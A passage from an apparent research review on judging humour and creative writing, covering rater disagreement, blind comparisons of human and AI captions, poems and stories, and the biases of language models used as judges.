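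Raters' nationality may matter more. *Beyond Laughter* (2026) reports five studies in which Chinese participants were more likely than Americans to produce and appreciate humour with a deeper meaning. If a joke contest pooled votes from both countries, the results would depend partly on how many people voted from each.

### One audience's jokes, another audience's votes

Tikhonov and Ivanov tested how well a model of one audience predicts another. To build the program that chose their MWAHAHA jokes, they asked a language model how the two jokes in each training pair differed, then reduced its answers to 17 features, such as wordplay and a clear punchline. They used a language model to judge which of two jokes had more of each feature, and fitted a simple formula to people's choices to estimate how much each feature mattered.

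They trained it separately on preferences from three sources: upvotes and downvotes on Reddit, raters recruited through Scale AI, and 2,543 comparisons on Humor Arena, their own website. The table shows how often each version predicted the preferred joke.

| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Scale AI raters | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Scale AI raters | 72% | 64% | 66% |
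| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The program trained on Reddit predicted Reddit's preferences very well but was close to useless elsewhere. The program trained on Scale AI's raters predicted Reddit's preferences 72% of the time, better than it predicted those of its own raters. Different tastes in humour don't quite explain these results, because they should make prediction fail in both directions.

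The Reddit version may have learned patterns peculiar to Reddit's data, where a joke's votes also depend on when it was posted and how many people saw it. The jokes also differed, since Humor Arena's were all machine-made one-liners. Reddit's preferences may also be easier to predict than a single person's, because combining many people's votes averages out some of the noise in each person's choice. Separating the effect of the audience from that of the material would require showing the same jokes to all three groups.

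Tikhonov and Ivanov also tried a pointwise version, in which the language model scored the features of one joke at a time. It was right less often than the pairwise version: 63% against 83% on Reddit, 58% against 64% with Scale AI's raters, and 45% against 77% on Humor Arena. This is good evidence that a model should be given both jokes together. Both versions used the same human votes, so the comparison doesn't show how to question people.

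Pointwise ratings by people may have separate problems. In *ManzaiSet*, Kawamura, Nakai and Rekimoto (2025) had 241 people watch up to ten Japanese comedy performances and rate each from 0 to 100. Some viewers consistently gave higher ratings than others, and performances shown later in the sequence got higher ratings. Kawamura and colleagues randomised the order, so neither effect should have favoured a particular performance on average, but both add noise. In a pairwise comparison, even a generous viewer has to pick one. However, pairwise comparison can require many more judgements. Fifty jokes need 50 pointwise scores but make 1,225 pairs, which is why Tikhonov and Ivanov compared only some of the pairs.

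### Disagreement as something to predict

Dataset builders usually treat disagreement as a fault. For *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a benchmark of 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, eleven expert annotators trained for eight hours, partly by discussing their disagreements over practice examples. A pair went into the benchmark only if at least two of its three annotators preferred the same text. This rule can exclude a pair only if annotators are allowed to call a tie, because otherwise at least two of the three must agree. A pair that divides readers 60 to 40 could easily be included, with one text marked as correct.

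The humour shared task HaHackathon made disagreement between raters one of the things to predict. Meaney (2020), in *Crossing the Line*, had criticised earlier humour tasks for averaging all raters' scores without regard to their backgrounds. For HaHackathon, Meaney and colleagues therefore recruited five Americans from each of four age groups, from 18–25 to 56–70, to judge each text. Raters who thought a text was meant to be funny scored it from 1 to 5 or said they didn't get it, which counted as 0.

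The organisers called a joke controversial if the variance of its ratings was above 1.79, the median variance in the training data. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If everyone gives a joke a 3, its variance is 0, and if half give it a 1 and half a 5, its variance is 4.

Thirty-six teams tried to predict which jokes were controversial, and even the winner scored barely higher than a system that flagged every joke would have. The task ranked teams by F1, which combines the share of flagged jokes that were controversial with the share of controversial jokes that were flagged. Flagging every joke would give an F1 of 0.624 and an accuracy of 45%, and five of the leading teams had exactly those scores. The winner had an F1 of 0.630 and an accuracy of 49%, which is lower than the 55% accuracy a system would get by flagging nothing. By contrast, the best system for telling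 jokes from other texts was 98% accurate.

The team in third place flagged any joke with a predicted funniness of at least 3. This rule makes some sense, because a joke can't get a very low average unless most people agree that it is bad. Meaney and colleagues calculated that the best rule of this kind would be right only 58% of the time, even with perfect knowledge of the averages.

The label may be partly to blame. With 20 ratings or fewer, chance can easily shift the variance by 20–30%, so many jokes near the cut-off would change labels if 20 new people rated them. The label also combines different kinds of disagreement. A joke that delights everyone under 40 and annoys everyone over 40 could have the same variance as one that divides people of every age. The organisers had recruited by age and could have labelled these two cases separately, but they gave teams a single yes-or-no label.

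## When people judge blind, do they prefer human or machine work?

In 2024, crowd raters and an expert both preferred the best human captions to a leading model's. Zhang and colleagues compared captions by Claude 3 Opus, one of the strongest models of the time, with the crowd's top ten. Six paid workers preferred Claude's captions 35.4% of the time, and a former *New Yorker* editor preferred them only 1.6% of the time. (A model judge, GPT-4 Turbo, preferred them 54.4% of the time.)

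The editor found the human captions "better phrased and more concise", whether or not they were funny, and added that AI "tends to be too verbose in almost any task". For the alien cartoon, Claude wrote, "Let's hit the food court first. I'm craving some Jupiter fries." This is one word shorter than the crowd's favourite, the death-ray caption, but the second sentence alone would have been enough.

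Claude 3 Opus is now several generations old. *On the Wings of Imagination* (Shang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer caption writer called HOMER, which looks for something odd in the picture and follows a chain of associations from it. For a cartoon of a meeting with gigantic coffee cups, it went from coffee to milk to cows and wrote, "HR says we can expense a cow now." The human caption was "Could you please pass me a cow?" Twenty people rated captions from HOMER and six other AI methods on a five-point scale. HOMER averaged 3.54 on one set of cartoons and 3.31 on another, while the next best methods averaged 3.16 and 2.56. (An appendix gives twelve raters and slightly different averages.) But these people rated no human captions, so their scores can't show whether HOMER is funnier than the human contestants. The paper also reports wins over human captions, but GPT-5 judged those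 comparisons.

In tests with memes, poems and stories, ordinary raters have mostly liked the machine's work at least as much as the human work. Better models can't fully explain this, because the poetry test used ChatGPT-3.5, which is older and weaker than Claude 3 Opus. The results also depend on whose work the machine's is compared with and who does the judging.

### Ten first drafts against the best of 6,000

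The caption test gave the humans a large advantage. Their ten captions were the ones the crowd had rated highest among about 6,000 entries, while Claude wrote only ten captions and all of them went into the test.

Suppose the contestants and the model were equally funny, so that the quality of every caption came from the same normal distribution (a bell curve). The top ten of 6,000 captions are the highest 1 in 600, and a caption must be at least 2.94 standard deviations above the mean to be among them. Their average quality is the height of the bell curve at that point, 0.00537, divided by 1/600, or about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean.

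| Captions | Expected quality (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|
| Best of 6,000 entries | 3.7 |
| Top ten of 6,000, on average | 3.2 |
| Best of ten model captions | 1.5 |
| Ten model captions, on average | 0 |

So a model as funny as the contestants should lose this test badly. To produce one caption rated 3.2, it would have to write nearly 1,000 and have a perfect judge pick the best. The real gap is a little smaller, because some captions reach the top ten partly through luck in the ratings.

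To estimate how badly such a model should lose, we can use the test in which workers and the editor compared the human top ten with captions ranked around 1000. Rank 1000 is about 1 standard deviation above the mean, so the gap in quality was about 2.3 standard deviations. The gap between the top ten and an average caption is 3.2. If the random noise in each judge's decisions is the same for both gaps, we can predict the results on the larger gap from those on the smaller one.

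| Judge | Top ten preferred to ranks 1000–1009 | Predicted wins against the top ten for a model as funny as the average contestant | Claude 3 Opus's actual wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid workers | 57–59% | 37–39% | 35.4% |
| Former editor | 94% | 1% | 1.6% |

Both verdicts are roughly what we would expect if Claude 3 Opus was about as funny as the average contestant. The editor's choices follow the crowd's ranking much more closely than the workers' choices do, so he rarely picks the weaker group. This makes his verdict look much harsher, though he may not have disliked the machine's captions any more than the workers did.

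This calculation is rough because it assumes that the judges also compared Claude's captions in groups, and there were only six workers. Caption quality may also not follow a bell curve. Most captions in the contest have similar, low averages, so rank 1000 may be only slightly better than the average entry. The predicted wins would then be higher, perhaps 41–43% for the workers and 6% for the editor, and Claude would come out below the average contestant.

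The right opponent depends on the question:

| Question | Human side | Machine side |
|---|---|---|
| Can a model write the funniest caption? | The contest's winners | The best of thousands of outputs, after equally careful selection |
| Is it funnier than a typical entrant? | Random entries | Random outputs |
| Could it replace a professional? | A professional's commissioned work | Work from the same brief, with the same chance to revise |

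*The New Yorker* chooses three captions to print each week from thousands, so its editors would care about the first question. Someone who wants a caption for a birthday card would care more about the second.

Unequal selection can also favour the machine. One of Shang and colleagues' measures counts a success for the machine if at least one of its five captions beats a human one. If all six captions came from the same distribution, the human caption would be the funniest one time in six, so the machine would succeed 83% of the time without being any funnier.

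### Instagram captions, memes and roasts

*AI Humor Generation* (2025) describes a fairer comparison, in which humans and the AI could both select their captions. Its program, HumorSkills, writes Instagram captions, has a language model rank them and shows only the best. For each image, 32 people rated 15 captions in random order on a five-point scale, without being told that AI had written any of them.

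| Captions | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Five most upvoted on Instagram | 2.35 |
| Five by HumorSkills | 2.27 |
| Five by GPT-4o alone | 2.06 |

HumorSkills closed almost three-quarters of the rating gap between GPT-4o's captions and the most popular human captions. The improvement can't be attributed to selection alone, because the program also looked for odd details in the image and learned from 80 popular comments. HumorSkills also wrote the highest-rated caption in the study, "minecraft character looking ahh", for an image of a man whose head looked square.

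A small lead for the top Instagram captions over HumorSkills is more likely than a tie, because the 95% interval runs from almost exactly zero to a human lead of 0.16 points. The paper is too generous to HumorSkills when it concludes that the two are equally funny because the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). The human captions may also have had less of an advantage than their upvotes suggest, since Instagram users had chosen them, while the raters came from clubs and classes at one university and may have laughed at different things.

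Wu, Weber and Müller's *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (2025) compared memes captioned by online workers alone, by workers with help from GPT-4o, and by GPT-4o alone. The workers were ordinary people who had four to five minutes to think of captions for an image and then picked their three favourites. The final sample had 150 memes of each kind, and 98 other people rated them.

Memes made by GPT-4o alone scored highest on average for funniness and creativity. Their lead came mainly from memes about work, and the differences for sports and food weren't statistically significant. People who used GPT-4o for help produced more ideas than people working alone, but raters didn't like their memes any better.

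Yet people working alone made most of the four funniest memes. Both results can be true if human memes vary more in quality. Suppose human memes' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and machine memes' scores average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.7. A random machine meme would score higher than a random human one about 60% of the time, but three times as many human memes would score above 2. Four memes are weak evidence that human memes vary more, though. If all three kinds of meme were equally good, people working alone would still make at least three of the top four about 11% of the time.

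Professional comedians are harder to beat. In a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Computational Humor (CHum 2026)*, Lemmens, Genette and colleagues compared GPT-4o's celebrity roasts with snippets from Comedy Central roasts. Participants rated the snippets blind, and their ratings of the human and machine ones didn't differ significantly, though a survey can easily miss a small difference.

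People read the snippets, so the blind test removed the performance as well as the author's name. This probably put the human comedians at a disadvantage, because people write roasts for the stage. In the same proceedings, Zribi, Cafiero and colleagues analysed 90 filmed stand-up specials and found that audiences laughed more during topics on which comedians moved less (a correlation of −0.75 across 24 topics). They connect this with performers standing still before a punchline.

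### Casual readers against Shakespeare

The poetry study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) set a model against some of the most admired writers in English. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, describes the design. They took five short, not very famous poems by each of ten poets, including Shakespeare, Dickinson, Whitman, Eliot and Plath. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of each poet and kept the first five, however bad. (One of its Chaucer imitations was just a shortened version of the real opening of the *Canterbury Tales*.)

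In one experiment, according to Scimex, 1,634 people tried to tell human poems from machine poems, and Davis reports that they did slightly worse than chance. In the other, people rated ten of the poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Those who didn't know who wrote the poems tended to prefer the machine's.

Generations of critics had selected the human poems, but this gave the poems no advantage here, probably because critics and casual readers want different things from a poem. About 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less. Porter and Machery suggest that participants liked the machine's poems because they were easier to understand. When participants explained their guesses about authorship, they said "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems.

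Davis agrees with this explanation but not with the study's title, where AI poetry is "indistinguishable" from human poetry. A simple rule classifies about 88% of the poems in the study correctly: a poem is ChatGPT's if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The participants could have used this rule, but they had no examples to learn it from. Davis also thinks that more accessible poets, such as Kipling, Frost or Dorothy Parker, might have done better.

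### The same stories before two kinds of reader

Chakrabarty and colleagues asked people and models to write up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author. Both received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's voice and an outline of what should happen. The human writers came from leading MFA programmes, earned $75 per excerpt and had as long as they liked.

The two groups of readers disagreed about the excerpts that models wrote from this prompt alone. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages that the test's outlines described.

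| Readers | AI excerpt chosen as better written, prompt only | AI excerpt chosen as better written, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MFA readers | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning changed the MFA readers' preference and strengthened that of general readers. When asked which excerpt sounded more like the author, MFA readers chose the fine-tuned model's excerpt 74% of the time and general readers chose it 80% of the time. Fine-tuning the model and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author.

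The test was even-handed, but it measured imitation. The MFA writers had to write about a page in another author's voice, from someone else's outline, while the fine-tuned models had been trained on everything that author had published. A writer using their own voice, or working on a whole novel, might do much better against the same model.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a study with the same numbers of pairs, but counts the majority vote on each pair instead of individual choices. After fine-tuning, the gap between expert and lay readers shrinks from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7, which is not a significant difference. But with 90 pairs, the margin of error on such a gap could be around 15 points. Chakrabarty and colleagues' analysis of individual choices, which seems more reliable, found that a clear gap remained.

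Popular quizzes have larger crowds but fewer texts. In March 2026, *The New York Times* published one by Kevin Roose and Stuart Thompson that asked readers which of two passages they preferred. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 people took part and 54% preferred the AI passages. *AI or Humans?* (mleddy, 2026) quotes the newspaper's explanation that an AI model chose an existing piece of strong writing and then wrote its own version. The AI passages therefore took their ideas from the human passages they were compared with, which the model had selected.

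The quiz had only five pairs. If the AI passage got 65% of the votes in three of them and 37.5% in the other two, its average would be 54%, and replacing a single pair could reverse the result. The passages were also short, and FlowingData (2026) expects human writers to do better on longer ones for now, because those need sustained coherence.

The fantasy author Mark Lawrence got similar results with eight stories of about 350 words each, some by AI and some by award-winning authors. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that readers couldn't reliably tell which were which and preferred the AI stories. Here too, using a few different stories could have changed the outcome.

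### Should the crowd or the experts decide?

The best argument for crowd ratings is that people write jokes to make an audience laugh. If thousands of readers find a caption funny and an editor doesn't, it is hard to say what the readers got wrong. Even Davis, who thinks Whitman's real poem is incomparably better than ChatGPT's cheerful, shallow imitation, accepts that preferring the imitation "may be perfectly reasonable". A poetry professor quoted in the University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?* also thinks the preference may be a matter of taste.

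Experts can also have narrow tastes. The 28 MFA readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study had written the human excerpts themselves. None judged their own work, but they may have favoured habits that writing programmes teach.

Trained readers, however, notice things that people miss when they cast a single quick vote, especially repetition. Excluding the Chaucer quotation, 42 of ChatGPT's 49 poems consist of four-line stanzas, and all but two have a regular alternating beat. A reader may enjoy the neat rhymes in one poem but would probably be bored after fifty, and no participant in the preference experiment read more than a few.

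Captions have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues measured how varied each group of ten captions was. GPT-4o's captions were about as varied in wording as the human top ten (0.96 versus 0.95) but much less varied in meaning (0.58 versus 0.75), so it was making similar jokes in different words. Votes on individual captions can't measure this.

Experts have read enough to recognise a cliché the first time a model uses it. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran their excerpts through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. Before fine-tuning, MFA readers liked an AI excerpt less the more machine-like it scored on Pangram, while general readers hardly reacted to the difference. Cliché density explained about 16% of this effect among MFA readers, and three measured features of style together explained about 25%, which leaves most of the effect unexplained.

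The crowd seems to be the better judge of a single caption on a website, since its members are the audience and will probably never see the model's other captions. The case for expert judges is stronger when the same readers will see a model's work every week, because experts may already dislike what ordinary readers would come to dislike later. Researchers could test this by having general readers read twenty machine-written stories before they vote. If their choices then moved towards those of the MFA readers, the experts would have anticipated the crowd's later judgment. If not, the two groups probably just have different tastes.

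### What happens when raters know that AI wrote it?

Porter and Machery's rating experiment also tested the effect of labels. They divided 696 people at random into three groups, telling one that the poems were by people, another that they were by AI, and the third nothing about who wrote them. According to Nature Asia, people who believed the poems were by AI rated them lower on 13 of the 14 qualities than people who believed they were by humans, regardless of who had written them. Because the groups were random, the label itself must have caused the difference.

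A similar preference for unlabelled AI work appears in visual art. Participants in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* couldn't reliably tell AI images from human ones, but they gave higher ratings to the images that were actually made by AI. That result depends on which human images the researchers chose.

Labels changed people's judgements long before AI. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave his students thirteen poems without the poets' names. George Orwell later recounted, in a passage Davis quotes, that the students praised some sentimental verse and disliked a sonnet by John Donne. Orwell thought most of them would have admired the sonnet if they had seen Donne's name.

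In *Not Human, Funnier*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an AI stand-up comedian that joked about being a machine, and 32 people found it funnier than an ordinary GPT comedian. This shows that the label "AI" needn't ruin a comedy act that jokes about it. It doesn't show that the label makes the same joke funnier, because the two comedians told different jokes.

Blind ratings are better than labelled ones for comparing the texts themselves. But a publisher that has to disclose its use of AI needs to know how readers react to the text and the label together, and Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that their blind test can't measure that.

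### When the style gives the author away

Judges may still recognize AI writing when the author's name is removed. The AI detector Pangram identified 97% of the prompted AI excerpts in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, and a person who has read a lot of AI writing might notice some of the same signs. GPT-4o's roasts also contained repeated phrases, although participants were poor at identifying the author.

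People vary in how well they can tell machine writing from human writing. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* summarises earlier research in which people judging newer models' work often did no better than chance, even when they felt certain. Readers of the *Columbia Journalism Review* did somewhat better when the magazine asked them which openings of news stories came from ChatGPT, with an average score of 59.87% across nearly 1,500 responses. Readers would score about that if they recognised the author one time in five and guessed the rest of the time.

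Even if only some raters recognise the machine's work, they can change the result. Suppose raters like human and machine captions equally, but 30% of them recognise the machine's caption and vote against it on principle. The machine will then win 35% of the time, almost exactly the workers' figure for Claude 3 Opus. We can't tell from the win rate alone whether the captions were worse or some raters were prejudiced.

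The same flaw can also make readers both recognise AI writing and dislike it. If a reader notices a tired metaphor, concludes that AI wrote the story and votes against it, the metaphor may have been a good reason to do so anyway. This makes the effect of fine-tuning hard to interpret. Pangram flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned excerpts, and MFA readers came to prefer them. The writing may have improved, or the readers may have stopped recognising AI writing that they would otherwise have marked down, or both.

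When researchers ask raters to guess the author as a check, the timing matters. Lawrence's quiz asked readers to rate each story and guess its author, so a suspicion could affect the rating. Lemmens and colleagues left the guesses to a second round. Even with a separate round, researchers can't just discard the votes of everyone who guessed correctly. Porter and Machery think that their participants expected to prefer human poems and so assumed that the ones they liked were human. If raters reason this way, those who correctly identify the machine's text will tend to be those who disliked it, and discarding their votes would make the machine look better than it is.

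It is safer to assign the labels at random, as Porter and Machery did, and measure how much they change ratings of the same text. Researchers can also remove the most obvious clues to authorship, for example by giving people and models the same word limit. With captions, the shared limit would also show whether the editor was really objecting to the length.

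## Can a model stand in for the human raters?

Human votes take time and money. MWAHAHA, the joke-writing contest, collected votes for almost three weeks, and a team that changes its system afterwards needs new votes on the new jokes. A *model judge*, a language model that compares texts in place of people, is much faster. In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) used one to compare 25,200 pairs of jokes in about 48 hours of computing. A person who spent half a minute on each pair would need 210 hours to vote once on them all.

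The speed is useful only if the judge's choices roughly match people's. Researchers usually check this with the same test that the paid workers took. They give the judge two human-written captions for a cartoon and count its choice as correct if the contest's crowd ranked that caption higher.

### The first caption judges

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues gave this test to several versions of GPT-4, pairing captions from the crowd's top ten with captions ranked 1000–1009. Each prompt included five solved examples from other contests. GPT-4 Turbo, working from a written description of the cartoon, was right on 67% of pairs. The paid workers scored 60.79%, but with only 200 pairs the difference could be due to chance.

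When GPT-4 Turbo compared groups of ten captions instead of pairs, its accuracy rose from 67% to 77.5%. That is clearly better than the workers' 57–59% but worse than the former editor's 94%. Averaging ten independent reactions on each side would have raised accuracy further, to about 92%. Perhaps the model misunderstood some of the cartoons, which would affect its opinion of all twenty captions at once. It was certainly weak at reading cartoons, since a version that looked at the picture instead of a description scored only 61% on pairs and 63% on groups.

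### Teaching a judge the crowd's taste

Zhou and colleagues first checked 379 descriptions that GPT-4o had written and found faults in 89. One cartoon shows two snakes meeting while one of them swallows an animal, but GPT-4o had described a snake and a turtle. Correcting the descriptions raised GPT-4o's accuracy on pairs from 70% to 73%. Adding explanations of why each caption might be funny raised accuracy to 76% when a stronger model, o1-preview, wrote them, but lowered it to 71% when GPT-4o did.

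They also tried personas, which are instructions to judge as a particular kind of person. The best of the nine was a female lawyer, at 76.5%, compared with 73.5% for no persona. Telling GPT-4o to be Bob Mankoff left it at 73.5%, while the real Mankoff scored about 85% on similar pairs. With 200 pairs per persona, the best of nine will usually look a few points better by luck. On the full test, GPT-4o with a persona and explanations got only 67.3%.

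Examples of the crowd's choices helped much more. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 cartoons and tested it on 100 other cartoons.

| Judge | Ranks 1–10 against 1000–1009 | Ranks 30–39 against 300–309 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned, with explanations | 82.4% | 63.2% |

Zhou and colleagues call this expert-level accuracy. Their five experts averaged 78% and 61.6% on similar pairs, so the description is fair for the average expert, though Mankoff did better than the model on both kinds. But the experts were picking the caption they found funnier, while the model was trained on thousands of examples of what this crowd likes. It may have learned *The New Yorker* voters' taste without getting better at predicting what anyone else finds funny.

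The fine-tuned judge may also depend less on the cartoon than one would hope. Correcting the descriptions raised its accuracy by about one point, from 81.3% to 82.4%. If about a quarter of the test cartoons had faulty descriptions, its accuracy on those cartoons rose by about five points, from perhaps 78%. This is weak evidence because many of the faults were small, but a judge that relied on how each joke fits the cartoon should lose more accuracy when the description is wrong. Much of its accuracy probably comes from the wording of the captions alone.

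### Training a model to reason like a captionist

Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, tried to teach the reasoning as well as the answer. They started with Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba that can read pictures. Their method, Incongruity-Resolution Supervision (IRS), relies on an old theory of humour, in which a joke presents something that doesn't fit and then gives the audience a way to make sense of it. The training has three stages:

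1. The model reads discussions among caption writers, editors' analyses and guides to writing captions. It only practises predicting the next word, as in its original training.
2. It learns from worked examples of how to choose a caption. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, wrote them from people's descriptions of the cartoons, GPT-4o rephrased them, and people checked them. In one cartoon, a giant amoeba fills an airline seat. The example rules out captions that have nothing to do with the scene and settles on "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats."
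3. The model answers questions and earns rewards, and training makes the rewarded kinds of answer more probable. It earns points for choosing the right caption and for setting out its answer properly. If the choice is right, it can earn more when a smaller model finds that the reasoning refers to things really in the picture and follows advice from a caption-writing guide.

The largest version, IRS-72B, scored 76.10% on the ranking task from Hessel and colleagues' benchmark. The same model without the training scored 55.58%, OpenAI's o3 scored 62.85%, and people without special expertise scored 65.61%. The stages seem to work best together. In the smallest version, the extra reading alone lowered accuracy from 55% to 52% and the rewards alone raised it to 59%, but combining all three stages raised it to 64%.

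It would be a mistake to conclude that IRS-72B is six points worse than Zhou and colleagues' judge, because 76.10% and 82.4% come from different tests. Hessel and colleagues' task sets a highly rated caption against an ordinary one, and Vural and colleagues describe it as built from finalists' captions. Zhou and colleagues took both captions from fixed places in the crowd's ranking. When Vural and colleagues tried IRS-72B on pairs of that kind, it scored 62.57% on the easier ones and 50.86% on the closer ones, which is about the same as guessing. On those pairs the untrained o3 did better, with 69.05% and 54.57%. (o3 dates from 2025, so newer models may do better still.)

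A professional captionist's scores varied even more, from 100% on Hessel and colleagues' task to 60% and 40% on the two kinds of pair from the ranking. Vural and colleagues suggest that professionals value originality while crowds like jokes that are easy to get. A simpler possibility is that the captionist follows the contest closely and remembered the finalists. The captionist also probably judged few pairs, since the scores are round numbers. Zhou and colleagues' experts did much better on the easier kind of pair.

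So a judge that is accurate on one set of human captions may not be accurate on another. Moving to machine-written captions, which researchers usually want the judge to rate, is a bigger change.

### Accurate about people's captions, wrong about a machine's

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo as a judge of human captions, then used it to judge models' captions. Its judgments of Claude 3 Opus's captions were far from those of the workers and the editor. The table shows how each judge compared the crowd's top ten captions with Claude's captions and with human captions ranked around 1000.

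| Judge | Wins for human captions ranked 1000–1009 | Wins for Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Paid workers | 41–43% | 35.4% |
| Former editor | 6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.5% | 54.4% |

Human raters liked Claude's captions slightly less than human-written captions ranked around 1000th. GPT-4 Turbo correctly judged the captions ranked around 1000th to be worse than the top ten, but it judged Claude's to be about as good as the top ten.

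The judge's figure equals 99 wins in 182 comparisons, which would fit the benchmark's 91 test cartoons judged twice each. With 91 cartoons, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the result is effectively a tie, not a win for Claude. The judge compared groups of ten captions. If the people compared single captions instead, their win rates would be closer to 50% than if they had compared groups, and the true disagreement between the judge and the people would be larger than the table suggests.

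A judge could be right about human captions and very wrong about a machine's if it ignored the joke and judged only the wording. Suppose it picks the more polished caption and guesses if both are polished or neither is. Among human captions, say 90% of the top ten are polished, compared with 50% of those ranked around 1000. The top-ten caption will be the only polished one in 45% of pairs. The judge will guess in another 50% and get half of those right, so it will be right 45% + 25% = 70% of the time, which would have been a respectable score in 2024.

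If a model's captions are always polished and never funny, this judge will prefer them to top-ten captions 55% of the time. The model's caption is the only polished one in 10% of pairs, and it wins all of those. The judge flips a coin for the other 90%, so the model wins half of them, which adds 45%.

These numbers are invented, and GPT-4 Turbo may have relied on something other than polish. The same problem arises with any feature that accompanies quality in human captions but that a model can produce without it. People who can't think of a good joke often write clumsy sentences too, whereas a language model rarely does. Testing the judge on more human captions wouldn't reveal the problem, because in those captions the feature does predict what people like.

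Sakabe and colleagues found a similar gap in Oogiri. People had rated the models' answers below the middle human answers, but model judges rated them about as highly as the most popular human ones. Sakabe and colleagues call this self-preference, but the judges also favoured answers by other models, so the bias may be towards model writing in general. That would fit with Fettach and colleagues' finding that, in Cards Against Humanity, models' picks matched one another's more often than they matched people's.

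### Five models in perfect order of size

Researchers need human votes on machine-written jokes to find out whether an automated judge can be trusted to rate them. Jatin Agrawal and Radhika Mamidi collected such votes for *Does Bigger Mean Funnier?*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Computational Humor (CHum 2026)*. Five models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with between 8 billion and 235 billion weights, wrote jokes on 50 themes. An automated judge ranked the five exactly by size, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times if size made no difference to its rankings. But the human annotators' votes showed no significant overall difference in how funny the models were.

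Both results could be right. Suppose 55% of people prefer the largest model's jokes to the smallest's. It would take about 385 votes to shrink the margin of error to five percentage points, the size of the lead over an even split. A judge with one consistent taste might choose the largest model's jokes 80% of the time, and then about 11 comparisons would be enough. In that case, the judge would be detecting a real difference that disagreement among people hides. Agrawal and Mamidi suggest a roughly similar explanation, that all five models' jokes reach a basic level of quality, which masks the effect of size.

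The votes give some support to the judge's order. On the themes where annotators agreed with one another, they significantly preferred the largest model (p = 0.039), so a result at least this lopsided would occur about 4% of the time if people had no preference. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because eight wins out of nine would give the same p-value, and a researcher who looks at a subset after finding nothing overall has an extra chance of a lucky result. It also concerns only the largest model, so it can't confirm the judge's order for the other four.

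The judge may instead have been responding to something other than humour. Agrawal and Mamidi found that, compared with the human annotators, it was severely biased by a joke's length and position in the prompt. If the larger models also wrote longer jokes, a preference for length could produce a perfect ranking by model size even if all the jokes were equally funny.

Other studies suggest how large these biases can be. *Small But Funny* (2024) reports that in about 20–25% of cases, a model acting as a humour critic chose the longer text when people had preferred the shorter one. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tests model judges on general questions in several languages. When people called two answers equal but the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. When judges saw pairs of English answers in both orders, they picked whichever came first both times in 18.9% of comparisons,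 and whichever came second both times in 2.2%.

Position bias is fairly easy to deal with. The researcher runs every comparison in both orders and counts a split verdict as a tie, so neither model gains from where its joke appears in the prompt. Swapping the order doesn't correct a bias toward longer jokes, but a word limit or an adjustment like Arena's style control would help with that.

### Does naming the mechanism help?

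Ajayi and Mitra try to make the judge's verdict less arbitrary by basing it on the General Theory of Verbal Humor, which describes a joke by six properties. The most important are the clash between two ways of understanding the situation and the logic that connects them. Others include the joke's target and its wording. In HumorRank, the judge receives a headline and two jokes. It gives a short reason, names a winner or a tie, and labels the winner's mechanisms, such as wordplay or absurdity, and the loser's faults, such as a cliché or a weak punchline.

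For a headline about countries celebrating World Cup qualification, the judge preferred a joke about a fan who takes credit for not washing his lucky socks for six months to one about a player who brings a ladder to take his excitement "to the next level". Most people would probably agree. The labels are less informative than the choice. One label is "incongruity", but according to the theory every joke depends on some kind of incongruity, so the label hardly distinguishes a good joke from a bad one.

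Ajayi and Mitra tried other methods that failed before settling on this one. A judge asked to rate jokes from 1 to 5 on four qualities gave 88.5% of them the same total. When asked to use a scale from 1 to 20, it put 82.7% between 13 and 16. An early prompt for comparing pairs encouraged long reasoning and produced ties about 62% of the time.

They also rejected GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges, because each chose its own jokes in 87.5% of comparisons over five headlines. Gemini does seem to have favoured its own jokes, which won only 63% of comparisons when Llama 3.3 70B was the judge and 56% when Qwen 2.5 72B was, though over many more headlines. The evidence of favouritism is much weaker for GPT-5, since Llama and Qwen chose its jokes 84% and 81% of the time. GPT-5 may have chosen its own jokes mainly because they were the ones that model judges choose most often.

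Llama became the main judge and Qwen the second. Their rankings of nine models were almost the same. On the MWAHAHA headlines, the rankings differed only in whether Gemini was above or below two of its rivals. So the ranking doesn't depend on which of the two judges is used, but both could score the same kind of joke too highly.

The more useful check compares the model's judgments with people's. Three Master's students judged 90 pairs of AI-generated jokes without knowing which models had written them. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for different pairs of raters.

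| Raters compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Two students | 0.33–0.45 |
| Llama and one student | 0.43–0.46 |
| Llama and Qwen | 0.51 |

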